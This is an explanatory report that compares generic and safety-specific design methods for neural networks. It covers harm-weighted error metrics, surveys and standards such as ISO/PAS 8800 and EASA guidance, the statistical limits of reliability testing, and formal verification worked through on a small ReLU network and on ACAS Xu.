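# Generic and safety-specific design methods for neural networks: what separates them and whether the safety-specific ones work better

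## What makes a design method safety-specific

A design method for neural networks is safety-specific if it targets harmful failures, meaning that its objective, guarantee or output refers to outcomes that someone has judged unacceptable. Generic methods, such as collecting more data or training a larger network, aim to raise average performance on a given task. A better network usually makes fewer dangerous mistakes as well as fewer harmless ones, so a safety-specific method is worth using only if it achieves something that general improvement would not.

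### Standard training and the generic toolkit

A network passes its input, for instance the pixels of an image, through layers of simple arithmetic. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each layer computes, and the last layer produces an answer. To set the weights, engineers assemble $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. They choose a loss function $L$, a formula that scores how far the network's answer $h(x_i)$ lies from $y_i$. An algorithm then changes the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss:

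$$\text{average loss} = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

This is standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation. A network can reach a low average error on the training examples by memorising them, so engineers keep back a separate test set and measure test accuracy, the share of those unseen examples that the network gets right. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe this score as an estimate of the error over the whole population of inputs from which both sets come. The estimate holds only while the network's inputs come from that population.

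Engineers use generic design methods to raise test accuracy. More data gives the network a denser sample of the situations it will face. Data augmentation makes extra examples by cropping, flipping or blending existing ones. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions, so the network fits less closely to the noise in its training set. Cross-validation holds out each part of the data for testing in turn, which helps engineers choose settings. An ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks. A larger model has more weights and can represent finer distinctions.

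None of these tools refers to harm, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) explains why a system with a low average loss can still be unsafe. The usual loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one and ignores how much a mistake harms a person. The training examples may come from different conditions than those of deployment, which sometimes nobody can know in advance. Even a representative sample may contain almost no rare situations, so the network's answers in those situations depend on assumptions built into its design. An average also describes performance over the long run, while a deployed system handles a finite number of cases. The earlier *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the example of a diagnostic model that doctors will use on only a handful of patients, for whom the maximum error matters more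 than the average. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones. Many of the dangerous situations for a road vehicle are rare.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of potential harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses the risk from a hazard as Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A chemical plant can lower the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, being located far from houses, or giving its workers protective clothing.

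Varshney and Alemzadeh define risk as the expected cost of an outcome. They count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its cost passes some threshold, so a missed tumour is a harm but a badly chosen news story on a web portal is not. Calculating an expected cost requires known probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown because of a lack of knowledge, they call this epistemic uncertainty, and they define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harm. In machine learning, "risk" means expected loss, whatever the loss measures, so even a film recommender that poses no hazard has a risk in that sense.

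Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. In the usual process, as the National Academies describe it, engineers identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, devise mitigations, turn these into written requirements, build the system, verify and validate it, and monitor it in use. The evidence often goes into a safety case, a structured argument in which every safety claim must be supported by evidence and reasoning. Gaining assurance is different from reducing risk. For example, verification, the attempt to prove that a given network meets a stated property, adds to what its builders know about the network but doesn't change the network itself.

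### Purpose, form and effect

There are at least three ways to decide whether a method deserves the label "safety-specific".

Under the purpose test, a method is safety-specific if people built it to prevent harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this criterion for the research field as a whole, arguing that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They reject a narrower definition limited to work that uses safety engineering methods, because it would exclude philosophical and governance research with the same aim. Purpose works well for defining a field but less well for classifying techniques, because the same technique can serve several aims and a good aim is no evidence of a good result.

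The form test looks at the mathematics. A method passes if it optimises, proves or checks something about unacceptable outcomes. Varshney and Alemzadeh offer an example in the spirit of an engineer's safety margin. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designers do not know about the conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss of network $h$ under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the loss of the best model they could have chosen had they known $\theta$. Instead of minimising an average, they then choose $h$ to minimise

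$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr),$$

the largest shortfall that any of the possible conditions could bring about. Anyone can check the form of a method by reading its definition. But a worst case over variations that never hurt anybody has the right form too.

The effect test is whether safety improves at a fixed level of general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting both a safety metric and a measure of general capability for every method. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones are also better at anomaly detection. A method that raises both scores along this trend makes a network no safer than it would have become by default. Some methods, however, improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues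 (2024) call this second kind of improvement differential safety progress.

Only the effect test bears directly on whether safety-specific methods work better than good general practice, and it is the hardest to carry out. Ren and colleagues point out that safety and ability are entangled, since a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but can do more damage when misused. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on failures in language-model agents, finds that the two are only partly correlated, and reports that safety-targeted training reduced vulnerability more than would be expected from general scaling.

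### Where the tests disagree

Data augmentation began as a generic method, and it can improve or worsen safety measures. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. A network with their baseline training misclassified 50.0% of images spoiled by blur, weather effects or digital corruption. Its anomaly-detection score was 77.7, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two popular augmentations made both results slightly worse. Cutout, which blanks out patches of the image, gave 51.5% and 74.3; CutMix, which pastes in patches from other images, gave 51.5% and 74.4. Their own method, PixMix, blends training images with fractals and similar intricate patterns. It cut the error to 30.5%, raised the detection score to 89.3, and improved the three other safety measures in the study.

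PixMix passes the purpose test because its inventors set out to improve safety measures. It fails the form test because the network still learns to give each altered picture its original label by minimizing ordinary average loss, and nothing in the procedure refers to harm. It does well on effect, but it also raises ordinary accuracy, so some of the gain may come from having a better classifier.

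Whether an ensemble passes the effect test depends on what it is compared with. Practitioners have long valued ensembles in safety-critical work because they give more cautious confidence estimates on unfamiliar data. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) confirmed that benefit over a single member of the ensemble, but it disappeared when they compared the ensemble with one larger network of similar accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, four copies of a standard network and one wider network reached nearly the same error score, and their improvements were largely on the same images. On shifted data, the ensembles did about as well as would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary data. An ensemble can therefore make a system safer and still fail the effect test, because a larger network would have done the same.

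A runtime monitor, a component that rejects inputs or outputs it judges unsafe, can have a safety purpose and a safety form without making the system any safer. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 inputs. Every prediction already comes with a softmax confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer, and rejecting the 500 least confident answers removes 120 of the errors. If an engineer then trains a separate monitor that also rejects 500 inputs and catches the same 120 errors, it costs money to build and run but has no safety benefit over rejecting answers by confidence. It could have had one if it had caught some of the other 80 errors.

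### Two detectors with the same accuracy

The choice of measure matters because two detectors with the same average error can miss different numbers of people in the car's path. Suppose a set of street scenes contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 980 are far from the car or walking away and 20 are close and in its path. Detectors A and B each miss 100 people, so both have an average error of 10%, but A misses 5 of the 20 people in the path while B misses 1.

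To score harm, give each person $i$ a weight $c_i$ for the damage a miss could do, and average the weights of the people missed:

$$R_{harm} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed}} c_i$$

If a distant person has weight 1 and a person in the path has weight 100, detector A scores (95 × 1 + 5 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.595 and detector B scores (99 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.199. The table also includes a detector C, which is less accurate than either.

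| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant people missed (of 980) | 95 | 99 | 139 |
| People in the path missed (of 20) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average error | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Harm-weighted error | 0.595 | 0.199 | 0.239 |

A and B have the same average error, and C has the highest. When errors are weighted by harm, A's error is three times B's, and C's is much lower than A's. B beats A if missing a person in the path counts at all more than missing a distant one, but C beats A only if it counts more than 11 times as much. When average accuracies differ, the ranking can therefore depend on the exact weights, and whoever chooses them has to justify them.

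Researchers have derived such weights in several ways. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) simply divides missed objects into safe and unsafe misses. *EPSM* (2025) combines how critical a situation is with how severe a collision would be, and takes severity from a model built on records of real pedestrian accidents. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, score each object from 0 to 1 on its distance from the car ($\kappa_d$), on how close it will pass if nothing changes course ($\kappa_r$), and on how soon that will happen ($\kappa_t$). The combined weight is

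$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t),$$

so one alarming factor is enough to make an object count fully. Their safety-weighted recall is, roughly, the share of all the criticality in a scene that belongs to objects the detector found.

They re-ranked nine car detectors by a summary score built on these weights, under 1,500 settings of the cut-off distances and times. The ranking differed from the conventional one in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was four metres. In the printed examples, taken from the settings with the largest changes in rank, the detector with the best conventional score loses first place. The margins are small, however, at 0.9264 against 0.9293 for the four-metre tolerance. Harm-weighting here mostly reorders detectors whose scores were already close.

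Weights can also enter the training itself. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, started from the focal loss, a common formula that shrinks the contribution of examples the network already finds easy. For a pedestrian whom the network detects with probability $p$, their version is

$$-\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\log p,$$

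where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fixed settings and $\kappa$ rises towards 1 as a collision becomes more likely. A higher $\kappa$ weakens the shrinking, so people in danger keep their influence on training. The team trained two standard detectors with and without the change and counted a pedestrian as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the distance was under 20 metres.

| | Overall precision score, ordinary loss | Overall precision score, adapted loss | Critical pedestrians found, ordinary loss | Critical pedestrians found, adapted loss |
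|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.476 | 0.474 | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| RetinaNet | 0.441 | 0.440 | 88.1% | 90.6% |

This result resembles the example of detectors A and B, since the overall score barely changed but detection improved where a miss is dangerous. In a control run, Lyssenko and colleagues weakened the shrinking equally for everyone. FCOS then found only 83.0% of critical pedestrians and RetinaNet 89.9%, which suggests that the gain came from treating the people at risk differently. However, the data held only 159 critical pedestrians, about 2% of the total, and the improvement amounts to five more people found by one detector and four more by the other. The training runs were not repeated, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

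A loss can also be safety-oriented in form but measure harm only loosely. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor whenever a predicted position is off by more than a threshold. Large errors are plausibly more dangerous than small ones, but the formula penalizes a large error equally whether the pedestrian is walking away from the road or stepping into it.

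### What a fair comparison needs

The ensemble result shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Researchers should compare a safety-specific method with the best generic alternative, and tune that alternative as carefully as their own method. Otherwise, any advantage they find may come only from the extra effort they put into their method.

A fair comparison also gives the safety-specific method and the generic one the same starting model, data and computing budget. If the safety-specific method needs four times the computing power, the generic network should also be trained with four times the computing power. Two monitors are comparable only when they reject the same number of inputs, since a monitor that rejects everything catches every error.

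The outcome measure has to track harm, as the weights in the pedestrian example do, and a score for general ability should appear next to it so that readers can see whether the system just got better overall. Methods that supply assurance need a different comparison because a proof does not lower a network's error rate. It makes sense to compare what the proof establishes with what ordinary testing would have established about the same network for the same effort.

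Mohseni and colleagues list larger networks, regularisation and data augmentation among their safety techniques, next to formal verification. By the form test those three are generic. The main families that pass it are these:

- Verification proves or refutes that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set.
- Adversarial training fits the network to the most damaging small input changes that an attack can find.
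- Harm-weighted training, also called cost-sensitive learning, makes dangerous errors count for more than harmless ones.
- Runtime monitoring checks inputs and outputs during operation and rejects the suspect ones or hands them to a person.
- Safeguards for language models include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering what goes in and comes out.

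## Which methods surveys and standards class as safety engineering

Surveys and standards record which methods specialists recommend for networks that could hurt someone. They can include a method even if nobody has measured its effect on harm. Many also list generic methods next to safety-specific ones.

### The Fraunhofer mapping study

*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) is a mapping study, which means it collects the literature on neural networks, sorts it into categories and counts what falls into each. Safety standards for conventional software, such as ISO 26262 for cars, require developers to apply a set of proven methods, and Adler and colleagues wanted to start a similar catalogue for neural networks.

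In September 2018 the team searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for computer-science papers that combined a term for neural networks with a term for safety or certification and a word such as "problem" or "risk". The search returned 885 papers. Two reviewers judged each one, mainly by its title and abstract, and kept 185, which the team cut to 43 after reading the full texts. A paper stayed in if it described a method for making networks fit for safety-critical use, or directly discussed the difficulties of doing so. A paper that merely applied a network stayed in only if a wrong output could lead to an accident that the system could no longer prevent, and the paper reported at least one problem with using a network there. The team also excluded 28 papers because it could not obtain their full text.

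From the 43 papers they extracted ten challenges and 54 methods. A method can count towards several challenges.

| Challenge | What developers have to do | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Find suitable ways to check a network | 23 |
| Assurance of safety-related properties | Justify confidence in those properties | 9 |
| Runtime safety | Assess and reduce risk during operation | 9 |
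| Training data | Cover the expected conditions of use | 8 |
| Generalisation | Avoid fitting too closely to the training data | 8 |
| Noisy data | Cope with noise in training and operation | 7 |
| Development paradigm | Organise the building of systems that contain networks | 6 |
| Interpretability | Understand why a network gave its answer | 5 |
| Convergence | Make sure that training settles on a good solution | 2 |
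| Adversarial attacks | Withstand deliberate manipulation of inputs | 2 |

These figures measure research attention. They include links the team itself added so that every method would belong to at least one challenge. Adler and colleagues conclude that methods exist for all ten challenges but leave open whether the methods work well enough. They did not compare networks built with a method to networks built without it.

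### Generic methods in the catalogue

Adler and colleagues do not separate generic methods from safety-specific ones. The next table does so for 14 of the 54 methods, using Adler and colleagues' descriptions and the form test (whether a method optimises, proves or checks something about unacceptable outcomes).

| Method | What it does | Form test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Holds out each part of the training data in turn | Fails |
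| Data augmentation | Adds geometrically altered copies of training images | Fails |
| Data preprocessing | Transforms the input data to improve training | Fails |
| Performance evaluation | Scores a network with general measures such as the F-score | Fails |
| Normalisation layer | Averages faulty values inside the network with correct neighbouring ones | Fails |
| Transfer learning | Reuses weights from a network trained on another task | Fails |
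| Formal analysis | Proves that a network has a stated property | Passes |
| Maximum resilience bounds | Prove how much disturbance of its input a network tolerates | Passes |
| Lyapunov stability monitoring | Watches for unstable behaviour during operation | Passes |
| Assurance case | Breaks a system's safety goals down into requirements for the network | Passes |
| Risk-aware resampling | Picks training examples with the unequal costs of errors in mind | Passes |
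| Safety margins | Limit a system's actions so that they stay clear of critical regions | Passes |
| Neuron coverage | Measures how many of a network's neurons the tests activate | Depends on use |
| Relevance visualisation | Highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer | Depends on use |

The F-score combines precision, the share of a network's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects it finds. It gives all errors of the same type equal weight, however much harm they could do. Neuron coverage and relevance visualisation can expose dangerous faults, but they are just as likely to expose harmless ones.

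The catalogue includes generic methods because the Fraunhofer team recorded the methods used in papers on safety-critical applications, and those papers used ordinary machine-learning tools. The entry for data augmentation, for example, came from a paper on recognising defects in the ground under railway tracks, and the one for preprocessing came from a paper on drones that avoid obstacles. The Fraunhofer team, not the original papers, linked cross-validation and the F-score to a safety challenge. The entry for the normalisation layer came from research on hardware faults, where averaging dampens a value that a faulty chip has corrupted, but most designers add such layers just to make training easier. The count of 54 methods therefore overstates how many techniques engineers have developed specifically to prevent harm.

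The catalogue also has gaps. The team searched only one database, and nobody double-checked the methods a colleague had extracted from a paper. The search predates today's safeguards for language models. The team also excluded systems in which a separate safety channel can step in when the network fails, because it considered the network's errors in those systems not safety-critical, although the list does include one such arrangement, the "safety bag". The catalogue mainly covers ways to make the network itself trustworthy, which is one of the two strategies that Adler and colleagues describe.

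### Safety criteria and assurance cases

In 2003, before modern deep learning, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* objected that better performance is not a safety argument. Networks in medicine, industry and defence had only advisory roles at the time, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. Kurd and Kelly observed that most work claiming to address this, including work on ensembles, aimed to improve generalisation, meaning results on unseen examples. An ensemble might do better on a test set, but engineers still could not analyse the function each member had learned, so they could not show that they had found and dealt with the hazards.

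They proposed four criteria instead:

- The network's mapping from inputs to outputs matches the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil answers that used to be right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside a specified set, either by suppressing them or by staying in a safe state.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input. Bounds on the output or a monitor could enforce this.

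Kurd and Kelly count an output as hazardous if it lies outside "a specified set or target function". If engineers specify a set of safe outputs, such as a range of permitted steering angles, the last criterion concerns harm. But if they use the target function, every wrong answer counts as hazardous and the criterion requires perfect accuracy.

The criteria are the upper part of an assurance case, a structured argument of the same kind as a safety case. The top claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a given function in a given setting. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they write down their assumptions. For a delivery robot that must not injure anyone on the pavement, the top claim might rest on three others: the network detects people within the robot's stopping distance, the robot brakes when it detects someone, and it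 also brakes when something covers its camera. Tests with people at that distance at dusk and in rain could support the detection claim, given an assumed top speed. If the operator later raises the speed, the stopping distance grows and the old tests no longer support the claim.

This exercise doesn't change the network's weights, but it can make a system safer if engineers find a claim that lacks evidence and fix the problem. Because a weak argument can look complete, Kurd and Kelly want analysis of the network's inner workings as well as test results. They warn that this has drawbacks. For instance, a designer may have to forbid learning after deployment because later changes would invalidate the argument, which makes the network less able to adapt.

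### Other classifications

Mohseni and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers and sorted safety techniques into three groups. The techniques they list include larger networks and regularisation. The first group, inherently safe design, covers attempts to make a network understandable, specify what it should do and verify that it does so. The second, performance and robustness, includes data augmentation and pretraining alongside adversarial training. The third, run-time error detection, covers uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. They consider the second group perhaps the most common in practice, and they regard networks that are provably free of error as an open problem.

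They include generic methods because they look at the dependability of the network, not the safety of the whole system, and define dependability as the ability to minimise prediction error. Any method that reduces error therefore qualifies. This is reasonable as a checklist for designers, who need accurate networks, but it removes the distinction that a comparison of generic and safety-specific methods depends on.

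*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, defines AI safety as the techniques, processes and methods that aim at compliance with applicable safety standards. This is a version of the purpose test in which the purpose is compliance rather than preventing harm. It depends on standards that, according to the survey, were written with little or no consideration of AI. The survey groups research by whether the AI is part of the product, keeps learning during operation, or is used in developing a safety-critical system.

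High accuracy alone does not satisfy safety engineers. For the most critical systems, standards limit the probability of a dangerous failure to around $10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of operation. In machine learning, 99% accuracy often counts as excellent. The two figures have different units, but a network that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. To meet the target, no more than one in 360 billion of those errors could lead to a dangerous failure. Most errors on single images are harmless, and the next image often corrects them. But even 99.99% accuracy would leave 3.6 errors an hour, so the design of the surrounding system has to provide the remaining protection.

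The overlap between these classifications is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because their authors draw on one another. Adler and colleagues took the assurance case partly from Kurd and Kelly, and Mohseni and colleagues cite an early report on neural networks from Europe's aviation regulator. Specialists evidently share a view of good engineering, but their agreement does not show that the methods reduce dangerous errors.

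### What standards and guidance add to ordinary practice

Existing safety standards fit neural networks badly. An analysis cited by Mohseni and colleagues found that about 40% of the car industry's software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. Standards bodies and regulators have been working on replacements, most of which concern the evidence developers must collect.

The National Academies describe a possible revised engineering process. Developers first divide the intended conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They then set an accuracy target and training data requirements for each scenario, rather than aiming for one overall average. Targets are stricter where an error would do more harm. Every learned component also needs a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Another detector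 must detect when the system leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Components must report calibrated uncertainty, so if a network assigns 99% probability to a pedestrian heading for one of several places, this should be true 99% of the time. Finally, a separate team draws up its own data requirements and checks the result.

The National Academies call this approach promising but do not claim that it has already made systems safer. They warn that the detectors are usually learned components that make errors themselves, and that engineers estimate their error rates from known examples of novelty. Nobody can check before deployment whether those examples resemble the novelty the system will encounter.

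ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state with respect to a particular hazardous event. An example is a circuit that stops a press when a hand comes near. Developers who follow this approach start from the hazard and its risk, and classify an AI component by its type of technology and by how much the system relies on it. Standard training involves neither step. The chapter on mitigation measures covers supervision functions and redundancy, but it also has headings for model compression and attention mechanisms, which are ordinary design choices.

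TR 5469 is a technical report that the certification company Nemko describes as guidance without mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is to have a part on requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples for TS 22440, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

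ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles and dates from December 2024, according to the functional safety company exida (2025). A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. The problems exida sees in verifying AI models all concern data: whether there is enough of it, whether it covers the whole operating domain, and whether it matches the model's actual use. A good score on a test set doesn't rule out any of these problems if the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

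The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail than most regulators. Its central idea is learning assurance, which aims "to gain confidence at an appropriate level" that the application supports its intended function (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the process that EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Engineers write requirements, assemble data to match them and fix the metrics before training starts. After training, they evaluate one final network on test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment. They then move the network to the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, since the transfer can change its behaviour. An independent check then establishes whether the data met the requirements and whether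 the team used it correctly throughout. Many careful developers already do parts of this, but the process adds the link from each step to a written requirement, the second verification and the independent check.

EASA's framework was still taking shape in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed March 2024 guidance on AI that assists or cooperates with people, a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and a June 2026 draft of new guidance. The draft, which was open for comment until August, extends to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA also suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants in early discussions, such as whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the applicant will detect declining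 performance after deployment. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification.

EASA expects its proposed specifications to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes a stronger expectation, that the new foundation should significantly reduce the operational risks of high-risk AI applications. Both are EASA's own forecasts, and neither is based on accident records from aircraft approved under the specifications.

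## What can be proved about a network, and what testing cannot show

No practical amount of testing can confirm that a system meets the strictest safety target of around $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour. Verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would have tried. But the tools can handle only some networks, and a proof helps only to the extent that the specified property rules out the accident people want to prevent.

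### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability $p$ on every trial. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ failure-free trials, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/n$. The same rule works for hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than $10^{-9}$ times per hour, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a single failure.

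Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would come after about 114 years. Testers would need to see about three failures, which would take 342 years in the same test, to have only a small risk of rejecting a good system or accepting one that is ten times worse.

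Butler and Finelli also looked at two ways around the problem. Engineers can extrapolate from the rate at which they find bugs, since each one usually takes longer to find than the last. For one program, the extrapolation implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take 340,000 years to find. Engineers can also run several separately written programs and take a vote, which works well if the programs fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together would require the same impossible amount of testing. This objection also applies to an ensemble of networks trained on the same data.

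Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with prior belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a thousand failure-free hours, there is therefore only an even chance of another thousand. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the system will run that long. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the $10^{-9}$ target excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

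A simulator running a million times faster than real time would get through 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. However, the result would apply to real operation only if situations, including rare ones, occurred as often in the simulation as they do in reality. Each answer must also be checked, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

These arguments apply to neural networks as much as to other software. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, conclude from them that black-box testing cannot justify trust in a safety-critical network, and that engineers need some knowledge of its inner workings or control over them. Testing remains useful for modest targets. Showing a rate of fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible for many projects.

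### From a property to a proof

To verify a network $f$, engineers first write down a property, which consists of a set of inputs $X$ and a condition that the output must meet for every $x$ in $X$. In image recognition, $X$ is often the set of all pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, and the condition is that the network still gives the correct label. A verification tool then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ that breaks the condition), or runs out of time.

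A very small network is enough to show how the tools work. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Two neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is their sum:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose an output above 0.25 would be dangerous. We then need to prove that $y \le 0.25$ for every input. Testing inputs one by one can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

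The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The expression $x_1+x_2-1$ also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives $h_2$ the same range as $h_1$. Adding the two upper limits gives $y \le 0.4$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores how the two neurons depend on the same input. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when $x_2$ is 0.4, and the second only when $x_2$ is 0.6, so they can't both reach it at once.

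Linear relaxation keeps some of that information. The graph of a ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. If the neuron's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, a straight line between the two ends of the graph never falls below it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, the right-hand side is $z/2+0.1$. Putting this in place of both neurons gives

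$$y\le \frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+0.1+\frac{x_1+x_2-1}{2}+0.1 = x_1-0.3\le 0.3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, so the bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but it still exceeds 0.25.

A tool can get an exact answer by treating the two sides of each bend separately. A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the tool has fixed the state of both neurons, the output is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find.

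| First neuron | Second neuron | Output $y$ | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | $2x_1-1$ | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | $x_1-x_2$ | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Active | $x_1+x_2-1$ | 0.2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover every possible input, so $y$ is never above 0.2 and the property holds. If the limit had been 0.15, the search would have found a counterexample, such as $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.5$, where $y$ is 0.2.

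Branch and bound combines splitting with the methods that need less computation, so that a tool doesn't have to check every case. It splits one neuron, calculates new bounds for each branch, and drops a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there. If it starts with the first neuron, it can drop the inactive branch right away, since $y$ is then just $h_2$ and can't exceed 0.2. In the active branch, linear relaxation still gives an upper bound of 0.3, so the tool splits the second neuron as well and finishes with three branches instead of four.

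### Why the number of cases explodes

Each added neuron can be active or inactive, so it can double the number of cases to check. With two neurons there can be 4 cases, with ten 1,024, and with 300 about $2\times10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If neurons did not switch between active and inactive, a network would be a single linear formula, which standard methods could check quickly.

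A tool only has to split the neurons whose input could be either positive or negative. If the bounds show that a neuron's input lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the neuron is always active and needs no split. A smaller set of network inputs leaves more neurons always active or always inactive, so a property that allows only tiny changes to one photograph is usually easier to prove than one about a wide range of situations. Tight bounds also help because they show that more neurons need no split.

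### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The best-known verification case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked a prototype that used neural networks to choose the advice. Their tool handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It corrects these mismatches during the search, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive states only if corrections alone aren't enough. In many cases it doesn't need to split any neurons.

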